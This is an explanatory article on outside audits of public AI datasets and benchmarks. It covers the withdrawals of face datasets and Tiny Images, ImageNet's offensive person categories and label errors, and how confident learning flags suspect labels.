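# Outside audits of public AI training and benchmark datasets: what they found and what changed

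## How public datasets are made and what an outside audit checks

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, web pages, exam questions with their answers, or bug reports with the code that fixed them. Developers train AI models on some datasets and test them on others. Many datasets are public, so anyone can download them, build on them and look for faults. An outside audit is a systematic check of a dataset by people who neither built it nor maintain it. Since 2019, outside auditors have found child abuse images, identity documents, racial slurs used as category names, exam questions with wrong official answers, and programming tests that reject correct code.

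A training dataset is the set of examples from which a model learns. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine-learning datasets, likens training data to a student's study guide and testing data to the final exam. Researchers worry about contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, because a model can then score well without having the skill being tested, like a student who has already seen the exam.

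Faults do different damage in training datasets and benchmarks. An illegal photograph or someone's passport in a training dataset does harm whatever a model learns from it. Inaccurate labels in training data matter less than one might expect, because models can learn a great deal from large amounts of noisy material, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) point out in *LAION-5B* for web images and their captions. In a benchmark, a wrong label causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, which affects every comparison that uses the benchmark.

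### Where training data comes from

The largest training datasets begin with a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies. The biggest AI companies run their own crawlers, but most other developers rely on Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and shares the results for free. Its August 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

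For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer about how they choose pages. The software scores each web domain by how closely other domains link to it, directly or through intermediaries, and fetches more pages from domains with high scores. Staff fight spam but otherwise leave the content alone. The director explained that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in some country needs the archive to include it.

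That leaves the cleaning to whoever builds a training dataset from the crawl. Builders typically keep one language, drop pages that contain words from a blocklist, delete duplicates, and run a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to keep pages that resemble a reference such as Wikipedia. One popular blocklist, Baack notes, is meant to catch pornography but also removes innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities, and the filtered datasets still contain a good deal of harmful text.

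Image datasets can come from the same crawls. Web pages often include alt-text, a short text for each picture that screen readers read aloud to blind users, and dataset builders can use it as a free caption. To make LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, Schuhmann and colleagues took pictures with alt-text from Common Crawl and scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture. They discarded about 90% of some 50 billion candidates as poor matches. The remaining captions don't always describe the picture. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, shows that site owners often write alt-text for search engines, as a string of product names and selling points. The dataset is also too large to check by eye. Buschek and Thorp calculate that a person working full-time would need 781 years to look at every picture for one second.

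LAION-5B is also a link index, which means its maintainers distribute web addresses and captions but not images. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites, where some will have changed or disappeared, so two teams that download from the same index a year apart end up with different datasets. An auditor can commit an offence just by downloading an image if it is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries.

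Older and smaller datasets rely more on paid labelling. The standard example is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's builders labelled them. They typed the name of each class, such as "whippet", into several search engines. Then they showed the results in a grid to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to tick every picture that contained a whippet. The builders kept the pictures that got enough votes. The workers were only checking the label used in the search. They never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were, so a similar-looking dog of another breed could easily get through.

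Chatbot developers also collect human judgements in the form of preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person judged better. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses to guide the chatbot's training.

### Where benchmarks come from

Some benchmark builders ask experts to write questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, contributors first had to show that leading language models could not answer what they had written. They made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine these questions and picked the final set. If the answer key (the reference answers used to score a model) is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong, and the faulty question can pass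 this test of difficulty. The human reviewers then have to catch the mistake.

Other builders take their tasks from software projects. *SWE-bench* (2023) gives a model a real bug report or feature request, and the model has to write code that passes the project's tests. The project's programmers wrote those tests with one particular solution in mind, so a different correct solution may not pass.

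A broken task is a benchmark task whose wording, environment or scoring makes its result an unreliable sign of ability. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In one, the prompt asks the model to sort records without specifying the order, but the test accepts only one order. In another, the prompt tells the model to search a project's history with a tool that isn't installed on the machine. In a third, a correct program fails because its output lacks a final line break.

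Builders also make derivative datasets by copying, filtering or relabelling existing ones, and these tend to inherit the originals' faults. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) traced annotation problems from ImageNet into a family of later test sets. Even some with entirely new photographs had these problems, because their builders had kept ImageNet's flawed list of classes.

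### What counts as an outside audit

The word "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. By this definition, a company's own staff can carry out an audit if they work separately from the engineers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "external oversight" for work by people with no employment or contract with the audited party. It adds that work by academics, journalists and nonprofits conventionally doesn't count as auditing unless somebody engaged them to do it, even though such people have exposed serious failures. Most outside audits of datasets are uninvited work of this kind, done by people who did not help build the dataset and have no power to change it.

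The maintainer, the person or organization that publishes the dataset and can correct or withdraw it, may also check it. Schuhmann and colleagues ran classifiers for pornographic and otherwise inappropriate images over their entire collection and published the scores, warning that the classifiers were imperfect. Such a check can be thorough, but the maintainer decides what to look for and how much to report.

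Testing a finished model differs from auditing its training data. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce a slur learns something about the chatbot but very little about which training examples were responsible. Finding that out requires access to the data, which companies seldom disclose. Birhane and colleagues observe that auditors therefore often study public datasets and try to generalise from them to the industry.

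An auditor can check whether the content is lawful and harmless, whether the dataset matches its documentation, whether the labels are right, and, for a benchmark, whether the score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a serious error caused by unclear documentation. In a popular dataset of blood tests and drinking habits, the last column only marks which rows are for training and which are for testing, but the documentation did not make this clear. Many highly cited papers treated that column as the thing to predict, which made their scores meaningless.

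### Ways of checking

The simplest method is to examine a random sample. Tsipras and colleagues drew ten images at random from each ImageNet class, 10,000 in all. Findings from such a sample apply to the whole dataset within a margin of error, but random samples are likely to miss rare items. If one image in a million is illegal, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one.

Running a classifier over everything removes that limit, but the classifier detects only the kinds of content it was trained to find, and it makes mistakes. Hash matching compares each file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known files, such as abuse images that child-protection bodies have already identified. Nobody has to look at the images, and false alarms are rare, but the method misses any image not on the list.

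To find label errors, meaning labels or reference answers that are wrong for their example, an auditor can have several people relabel the same items and compare their verdict with the original. How the auditor asks the question matters a lot. Tsipras and colleagues used predictions from ten models to shortlist plausible labels for each image, so that workers had to choose among classes instead of approving a single proposed label.

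Relabelling is slow, so many auditors begin with statistical flagging. A program picks out items that look odd, perhaps because several models disagree with the label, and people review only those. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) treats such tools mainly as a guide to where to start looking, and leaves people to judge what is wrong with an item. AI agents can now also flag items by reading a task's instructions, files and tests.

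### Precision, recall and the denominator

Precision and recall measure how well a method flags faulty items. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that get flagged. Wang and colleagues measured both for their AI auditing tool on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI models. The benchmark's maintainers had independently prepared fixes for 21 separate problems. The tool reported 24 problems, 14 of which matched the maintainers' list, so its recall was 67% (14 of 21) and its precision was 58% (14 of 24).

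The precision figure is probably too low because it counts every finding missing from the maintainers' list as a false alarm, and that list was incomplete. When Wang and colleagues had people examine 11 findings on tasks outside the list, the reviewers confirmed 8. Recall may be too high because it leaves out faults that neither the tool nor the maintainers noticed.

The precision of a program that flags label errors is easy to mistake for the error rate of the dataset. Suppose a program flags 500 pictures in a dataset of 10,000 labelled pictures, and reviewers find that 300 of the 500 have wrong labels. The program's precision is 60%, while the reviewers have shown that at least 3% of the whole dataset is mislabelled. To estimate the full error rate, someone has to check a sample of the 9,500 pictures that the program didn't flag. If 1% of those are also wrong, there are about 95 more errors.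 The dataset's error rate is then close to 4%, and the program's recall, the share of all errors that it flagged, is about 76%.

The error rate an audit finds can depend heavily on how its images were chosen. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all of ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to score their models, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. In an earlier exercise, they had taken difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their own trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer, or added it to theirs, in about half of the cases. Because these images were chosen for the disagreement, that figure doesn't show how many of the annotators' labels were wrong overall.

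The numerator can also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues' AI tool flagged major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The denominator rightly includes every task they examined, but people have confirmed only a small part of the flags. False alarms push such a figure above the true rate and missed faults push it below, and the figure alone does not show which effect is larger. The result also depends on what counts as an error. A third of the images in ImageNet's validation set show objects from more than one class, though each has only one official label. An auditor who counted incomplete labels as errors would report far more than 12%.

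### What a maintainer can do about it

A maintainer who learns of a fault can stay silent, correct the data, issue a new version or withdraw the dataset. Most maintainers have no obligation to choose one over another. Ciston writes that there is no standard procedure for auditing, updating or removing datasets, and no central place to record problems.

Corrections can cause confusion if the maintainer does not number the versions. Longjohn and colleagues report that several versions of Iris, a small table of flower measurements long used by students, circulated for years with different values for a few flowers, so published results on it may not be comparable. Releasing the correction as a separate dataset avoids this problem, but people may keep using the old one. A researcher found that the documentation of a 1994 German credit dataset had mixed up the codes for eight variables. She worked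 out the right codes from the original papers and donated a corrected edition in 2019, but much research has still used the faulty one.

Withdrawing a dataset is the most drastic response, and maintainers often handle it badly. In three of six prominent cases that Longjohn and colleagues cite from earlier research, the creators gave no reason for taking the dataset down. Researchers who find a surviving copy may not know it has a problem, and withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers.

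## Face photographs and offensive categories, 2019–2021: withdrawals and the copies that remained

In 2019 and 2020 the maintainers of several well-known image datasets withdrew or reduced them after outsiders examined where the pictures came from and how the people in them were labeled. The complaints were about consent, surveillance and insulting labels. ImageNet's many wrong object labels were not a factor in these changes. Researchers kept using much of the data after it was removed from its official websites.

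### Faces collected for surveillance research

Adam Harvey, an American researcher based in Berlin, spent years collecting datasets of faces and tracing who used them. By April 2019 he had gathered more than 300 and identified some 5,000 academic papers that cited them, according to *Who's using your face?* (2019), a Financial Times feature that drew on his work. He and the technologist Jules LaPlace published their results on a website called MegaPixels, later Exposing.ai. For each dataset they looked up the papers citing it, checked that the researchers had used the data, and mapped the researchers' institutions. This method finds only published use, so it would miss a security contractor who downloads a dataset and writes no paper.

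One of the datasets was MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers published in 2016 for training face recognition systems. It held about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web without their consent. Microsoft also released a list of one million names, as Harvey (2021) explains in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, and other researchers could use it to gather photographs of the 900,000 people not in the dataset. One team linked to SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, used the list to collect about 7 million images of another 285,000 people. Microsoft called the people in the dataset celebrities, but Harvey found 798 whose short biographies contained the word "journalist", with 69,219 photographs between them. The dataset also included 104 photographs of the film-maker Laura Poitras, a critic of surveillance.

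DukeMTMC contains video of students at Duke University in North Carolina. Carlo Tomasi, a computer scientist there, and his colleagues used eight cameras to film about 2,000 people walking between classes on one day in March 2014. In 2016 they published the footage as a benchmark for programs that follow a person from one camera to the next. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that MegaPixels traced 143 of the papers that used the dataset, or 48%, to China and 57 to the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and four companies that had supplied the police with surveillance technology. Harvey (2021), in *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset*, also lists the US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft among the users. He points out that all of them used the dataset as its makers had intended,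 so he objects to the purpose itself. The people filmed could not remove themselves from the copies.

The press coverage of April 2019 prompted Duke's ethics board to investigate. The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it, but the team had filmed outdoors and posted everything on a public website. Duke closed the site on 25 April. Tomasi apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper. He wrote that he had never worked on face recognition, and that his team had put up posters offering to erase anyone's data but had received no requests. The outside investigation showed who was using the footage, but the breach of protocol became known only when the university compared the project with its own records.

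Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M offline at about the same time, without an announcement. When the Financial Times asked in June, the company said that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over" and that the employee who ran it had since left. The newspaper's report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, quotes Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher who suspected that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about European data protection law. Microsoft said it knew of no such problem. Publicity is a likely cause, since Microsoft acted within days of the newspaper's first report, but the company never gave an ethical reason. Stanford University withdrew a third dataset from Harvey's collection, made up of images of customers in a San Francisco café taken from a livestreaming camera.

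### ImageNet's categories for people

The full ImageNet is much larger than the 1,000-class subset that most researchers use. Its 2011 version had 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Each category takes its name from a set of synonyms in WordNet, an English dictionary database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling in 1985. Of the 21,841 categories, 2,832 describe kinds of people.

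In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, whose name was on Microsoft's list of one million, published an essay on these categories and showed the material in art exhibitions. They found abusive and outdated terms for people, including racial and sexual insults, attached to photographs of strangers. Other categories, such as "debtor" and "snob", describe things nobody can see in a photograph. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) traces both problems to WordNet.

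The ImageNet team was already working on this. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2009 the builders had dropped every category whose WordNet definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". WordNet did not mark all its insults, so many remained. The team later had its own annotators sort the 2,832 categories for people by hand into "offensive", "sensitive" and "safe", and they put 1,593, or 56%, in the first two groups. "Sensitive" covers terms that offend only in some contexts, such as words for a person's religion or sexual orientation, so the 1,593 are not all slurs. Removing them all took out 600,040 images and left 577,244 in the remaining categories for people.

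In a second test, online workers rated 2,394 of the categories from 1 to 5 for how easily the word brings a picture to mind, and the median score was only 2.36. Yang and colleagues use the category "Bahamian" to explain why a low score matters. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures and workers agree most readily on those, so most of the category's pictures show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A model trained on these pictures learns to associate the category with the costume. Only 158 categories for people passed both tests. The version that the team released in 2021 has about a million fewer images and 19,167 categories, which equals the old total minus the 2,674 that failed.

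It is unclear how much credit the critics deserve. Yang and colleagues write that they alone conceived the project, that it began in September 2018, and that they disabled downloads of the full ImageNet in January 2019. Luccioni and Crawford, the latter a party to the dispute, describe the new version as a response to academic criticism and public debate. The team's dates suggest that its clean-up began before the essay appeared, though the public argument may have affected the clean-up's extent and speed.

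The categories had by then been online for about ten years, and the words were already offensive in 2009. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, suggest some reasons for the delay. The public had begun to worry about training data, and the field had come to expect more of people who make datasets. Researchers could also publish criticism more easily, partly because a conference on fairness and accountability in computing had started in 2018. These are hypotheses, as the three say, but they would explain why so many audits of old datasets appeared within two years.

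### A census of the people in ImageNet

The clean-up did not change the 1,000-class subset. It has only three categories for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in pictures of dogs, umbrellas and swimsuits. In *Large Datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the Silicon Valley startup UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, set out to count them.

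They first used existing programs to count the faces in about 1.3 million images, estimate each person's age and gender, and score the images for sexual content. One program found 101,070 people in 83,436 images, about 6% of the total. A second program, more prone to false positives, counted 132,201 people in the training images alone.

Both programs probably missed many people. The ImageNet team later ran a commercial face detector over a slightly larger set of 1,431,093 images and had people check what it flagged. Luccioni and Crawford report that this found 562,626 faces, spread across 17% of the images. The team also released a version with the faces blurred, on which models recognised objects almost as well as before. It had announced in October 2019 that it was working on blurring, so the 2020 audit did not prompt that work either.

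The estimates of age and gender are weaker still. By the first program's count, almost three-quarters of the people were men. The two programs' results correlated strongly on which classes contained many people (0.97) but much less on how old the people were (0.57). Prabhu and Birhane call guessing gender from a photograph scientifically flawed and acknowledge the paradox of using such programs in an ethical audit. The census is most useful for deciding where a person should look.

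To search for pictures taken or published without the subject's consent, they used a classifier that gave each picture a probability of being pornographic, sexually suggestive and so on, then averaged the scores over each class. Bikinis scored highest, followed by two classes of swimsuit, miniskirts and brassieres. This produced a shortlist of about 7,000 images, which five volunteers checked by hand. The final list included only images that all five agreed belonged to one of four types: pornography, exposed private parts, pictures taken up a woman's skirt, and voyeuristic pictures taken on beaches. The paper gives the total as 61 in one place and 62 in another; 24 of them were beach pictures in the bikini class.

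That is less than 1% of the shortlist and about one in 20,000 of all the images, but neither figure is an estimate of how common such pictures are. The true number is probably higher, because the shortlist came from the highest-scoring classes, the volunteers had to be unanimous, and nobody checked the remaining images. Context also made some cases hard to judge. One explicit picture in the kimono class was by the art photographer Nobuyoshi Araki, and having a copy would be a crime in some countries.

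Prabhu and Birhane ran some of the photographs of women through search engines that look for other pictures of the same face, and easily identified the women, who included teachers, medical professionals and professors. They told the maintainers but did not publish how many women they had identified or where the pictures were, for fear of drawing attention to them. They did publish the hand-checked list of image files, partly so that researchers in countries with strict laws could deal with those images. They also found infants and children in 30 classes, including "bassinet", "crib" and "bib".

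### Slurs as search terms in 80 Million Tiny Images

The same audit covered 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million thumbnails that researchers now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University had created in 2006. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, the builders copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, and a program ran each noun through image search engines and downloaded the results. The search term became the label. Tiny Images had no step to confirm that a picture matched its label, whereas ImageNet's builders had paid workers to check each picture against its category.

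Prabhu and Birhane found the worst faults in 80 Million Tiny Images by reading the category names and counting the pictures under the slurs. Nearly 2,000 images had the N-word as their label, and other categories included "rape suspect" and "child molester", according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The dataset was then about 14 years old, and more than 1,700 papers had cited it. Prabhu and Birhane believed theirs was the first critique of it.

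Prabhu and Birhane call the cause the WordNet effect. Dictionaries have good reason to record slurs, since people use them, but when a program searches for images of every noun in one, slurs become labels on photographs of people who have never heard of the project. Any dataset that takes its categories from WordNet can pick up the same words. In ML-Images, a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent, Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had marked for removal.

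The maintainers withdrew Tiny Images within days, after the news site The Register alerted MIT to the findings (The Next Web, 2020). In a public letter, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman apologised, said the dataset would not return, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They explained that the dataset was too large, and its 32-by-32-pixel images too small, for people to check by eye. They also wrote that the offensive images alienate people whom the field is trying to include, and contribute to bias in systems trained on them.

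Prabhu and Birhane had asked the maintainers of Tiny Images only to remove the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team was doing. That would have been simple, but it would not have removed all the pictures taken up women's skirts, which could be under any label. Nobody could find every such picture among 79 million thumbnails, so the maintainers had a good case for withdrawing the whole dataset.

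The withdrawal did not extend to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets drawn from Tiny Images that students and researchers still use to test image classifiers. The makers of CIFAR-10 had relabelled its pictures under ten harmless names such as "ship" and "frog", so the slurs did not carry over. *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases*, a news item from the time, noted the connection and reported no known biases in the two datasets. CIFAR-100 raises more concern about consent because it has categories such as "woman" and "baby".

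### Tracing the withdrawn faces

Harvey told the Financial Times in June 2019 that nobody can make a dataset disappear once people have downloaded it. MS-Celeb-1M was already on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, where users had downloaded it 44 times by 10 June. That October, the organisers of a face recognition competition at a major conference offered entrants 25 gigabytes of faces cropped from it. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the dataset, and they released a smaller version of it.

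Peng and colleagues measured this survival systematically. They studied MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 face dataset whose maintainers never withdrew it. They listed the derivatives of each, counting both datasets built from the original pictures and pretrained models, which are already trained on the data and which others can download and adapt. They then used an academic search engine to find every paper that cited an original or one of its better-known derivatives. They found about 1,400 papers for each of the two withdrawn datasets and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled papers from each set, 946 different ones in all, and one member of the team read every sampled paper to see which data it had actually used.

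Both withdrawals took place in April 2019. For papers published in 2020, the sample showed the following.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in 2020 papers | 73 | 54 |
| Of these, through the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Through derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Through pretrained models | 0 | 26 |
| Original dataset still online | No copy found | Academic Torrents and Archive.org |
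| Derivative datasets still online with original images | 2 | 5 |
| Code repositories still offering pretrained models | None found | 20 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers on each withdrawn dataset, so the full numbers for 2020 would be roughly 365 and 270. These estimates are low because the list of derivatives was incomplete and the study did not cover use outside published research. But some of the 2020 papers must describe work that was finished or under review before April 2019. The counts show that use continued, but not how many researchers knew of the withdrawal and ignored it. They also stop at the end of 2020, so they don't show whether use declined later.

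The withdrawal of DukeMTMC nearly ended use of the original dataset, but 63 of the 73 uses were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for testing whether a program can recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras. Its makers apparently produced it automatically from the original video's annotations, without having to film or label new people. It was far more popular than the original, and it stayed online. Tomasi wrote, truthfully, that he had never worked on face recognition, but others had also made a face recognition dataset from his footage.

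Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 enabled a new and ethically doubtful use. One added masks to the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that programs could learn to recognise masked people during the pandemic. Seven added personal labels such as gender, race or attractiveness.

The use of withdrawn photographs is hardest to stop when it happens through pretrained models, which retain what was learned from the photographs but don't contain the image files. The dataset's licence terms also tend to get lost. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M and forbidden redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on it, and only three passed on the restriction to non-commercial use. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. It was legally unclear whether a restriction on data also applied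 to models trained on it, and programmers in online discussions said most people assumed it did not.

The two maintainers added to the confusion by the way they withdrew their datasets. Neither asked people to stop using the data. Tomasi explained himself in a student newspaper, while the dataset's web address returned an error. Microsoft's site disappeared along with the licence that forbade copying. Reddit users asked where they could still get the datasets, and two mentioned the privacy investigations in the same post. The Tiny Images letter was much clearer, but Peng and colleagues did not count how many people kept using that dataset, so there is no evidence on whether clear wording works better.

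Luccioni and Crawford later checked 65 models in a popular public library to see which version of ImageNet each had trained on. Twenty of the models came out after the cleaned full version, but only one of the 65 used it. Twenty-four used the 2011 version, which has all 2,832 categories for people and is no longer available on the official website.

### Objections to withdrawal and proposals for doing it better

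Prabhu and Birhane were wary of their audit leading only to deletions. They argue that any quick fix may hide the problem and give a false sense of having solved it. They attribute the problem to the incentives and habits of a field that treats ethics as an afterthought and strangers' photographs as free raw material. Later events support their view. Two years after Tiny Images went offline, the far larger LAION-5B appeared, and its maintainers eventually had to withdraw it too.

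Prabhu and Birhane also worry about datasets that outsiders cannot examine. Google has used an internal collection of more than 300 million images, JFT-300M, in many well-known papers without publishing it. ImageNet had faults, but outsiders could inspect it, and Prabhu and Birhane want large datasets to stay open so that people can audit them. Withdrawing a dataset makes such audits harder. Crawford and Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote on this point, warn that when a dataset vanishes, nobody can study how it affected the systems that still depend on it. They call for ways to give researchers access without repeating the harm.

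Several proposals would make withdrawal more orderly. Peng and colleagues want maintainers to announce that they have withdrawn a dataset, explain why, and have that notice shown wherever copies or derivatives remain. The documentation and licence would stay online in a permanent repository after the data has gone. None of the 38 datasets Peng and colleagues checked had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 papers told readers where to find the data. The proposals would also have licences say whether they cover trained models, and require anyone planning an unusual derivative to ask first. Conferences could require authors to name their datasets and check whether any has been withdrawn, much as some journals ask authors to check their references for retracted papers.

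Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, prefer that maintainers revise datasets rather than withdraw them. Each revision would remove the faulty material, list what was removed and explain why. They accept that some faults may remain in a very large collection, which was the Tiny Images maintainers' reason for giving up on repair. Revision suits ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people better than Tiny Images' 79 million thumbnails, because a small team could read the categories one by one.

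Prabhu and Birhane want ethics boards to be mandatory for anyone assembling a large image dataset. Peng and colleagues doubt that boards would help much, because many datasets fall outside the legal definition of research on human subjects and, under US rules, boards are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the research. The Duke case partly supports both views. The board had set conditions that would have kept the footage off the open web, but the team ignored them, and the board found out only after the press had written about the dataset.

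Someone has to do all of this work for years after publication. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work already earns little recognition and that a duty of care might discourage them further. An independent organisation could take over the job, but the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* predicts that it would struggle to find funding, and that academics would get little credit for such work while their field rewards record scores. In a post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Narayanan suggested that the National AI Research Resource could do part of the job by looking after the datasets it hosts. The resource was then a proposed US service offering computing power and data to academics.

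## Wrong labels in image test sets, 2020–2024

The clean-ups of 2019 to 2021 dealt with ImageNet's pictures of people and did not change its object labels. Researchers had treated those labels as correct for most of the previous decade. They measured progress by top-1 accuracy, the share of the 50,000 validation images for which a model's first choice matches the official label. (They used the validation set because the labels for ImageNet's separate test set are secret.) By 2020 the best models scored about 88%. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) list 29 models in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, and most neighbours in the ranking are less than one percentage point apart.

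Researchers published gains of half a percentage point, or 250 images, as progress, although the 12% error rate that Volkov and colleagues found implies about 6,000 wrong labels. Researchers also trusted the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose test sets have only 10,000 images each.

### Why one label per image fails

Many photographs show more than one thing. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a photograph of a cluttered desk with objects from at least 12 ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and an iPod. The official label is "computer mouse", so a model that answers "monitor" gets no credit.

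Models can still score well on such pictures by learning which of several correct labels the dataset's builders tended to choose. For images officially labeled "desktop computer", Beyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, then one of the best models, matched it 71% of the time. Some of this may be legitimate, since a web search for desktop computers tends to return pictures in which the computer stands out. But part of the score probably comes from guessing the original search term.

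Other classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", for "bathtub" and "tub", and for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet, the dictionary behind the class list, defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the builders collected images of sunglasses for both classes. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, South American wild cats and many tigers, which have their own class. Every validation image in the class "canoe" shows a kayak, and there is no kayak class.

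Kisel and colleagues also compared the images pixel by pixel. They found 797 validation images with an exact copy in the training set under a different label, so a model that repeats the training label gets the validation image wrong. The validation set also contains 29 pairs of identical images with different labels, and a model that gives the same answer for both images in a pair gets at least one wrong. Removing these duplicates raised one model's accuracy from 85.56% to 86.57%, a larger gain than many published improvements.

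### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

A well-known method of statistical flagging is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe and which they released as a free software package called cleanlab. It needs only the given labels and a model's predictions, so it works for text and sound as well as images. It has four steps:

1. Get predictions for each item from a model that did not train on it, since a model that did might just repeat a wrong label. The usual way is to split the data into several parts, train on all but one, predict the part left out, and repeat for each part.
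2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the model gives to images labelled "dog". If the model tends to be overconfident about dogs, the threshold for dogs will be high.
3. Count the images in a table of given labels against likely true labels. An image counts as a likely dog if its probability of "dog" reaches the threshold for dogs. If it reaches the thresholds of two classes, the class with the higher probability wins. If it reaches none, it stays out of the table.
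4. Flag the images whose given label differs from their likely label, and put the most suspicious first.

Suppose that five images have the label "fox" and five have the label "dog", and that a model gives them these probabilities:

| Image | Given label | Probability of fox | Probability of dog | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | fox |
| 2 | fox | 0.80 | 0.20 | fox |
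| 3 | fox | 0.70 | 0.30 | fox |
| 4 | fox | 0.45 | 0.55 | none |
| 5 | fox | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 6 | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 8 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 9 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 10 | dog | 0.65 | 0.35 | fox |

The threshold for "fox" is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.15, which is 0.60. The threshold for "dog" works out at 0.80. The counts are then:

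| | Likely fox | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fox | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled dog | 1 | 4 |

Confident learning flags images 5 and 10. A simpler rule that flagged every disagreement between model and label would also flag image 4, which the model gives a 0.55 probability of being a dog. Confident learning leaves image 4 out because 0.55 is low for this model, which usually gives dogs about 0.80.

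The method also uses the table to estimate the total number of errors. The table includes only four of the five images labelled "fox", so the method scales that row up to five, which turns its one suspected error into 1.25. Adding the one error in the other row gives an estimate of 2.25 errors in ten images, or 22.5%.

Confident learning assumes that every item has a single true label, which is false for much of ImageNet. When Northcutt and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet's training images, the largest group of suspected errors was 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like "missile". Another 433 were labelled "missile" but looked like "projectile". These counts reflect the list of classes more than careless labelling. The method also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. People probably do confuse a leopard with a jaguar more often than with a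 bathtub, but they also make more mistakes on a blurred or distant leopard than on a clear one, which the method does not account for.

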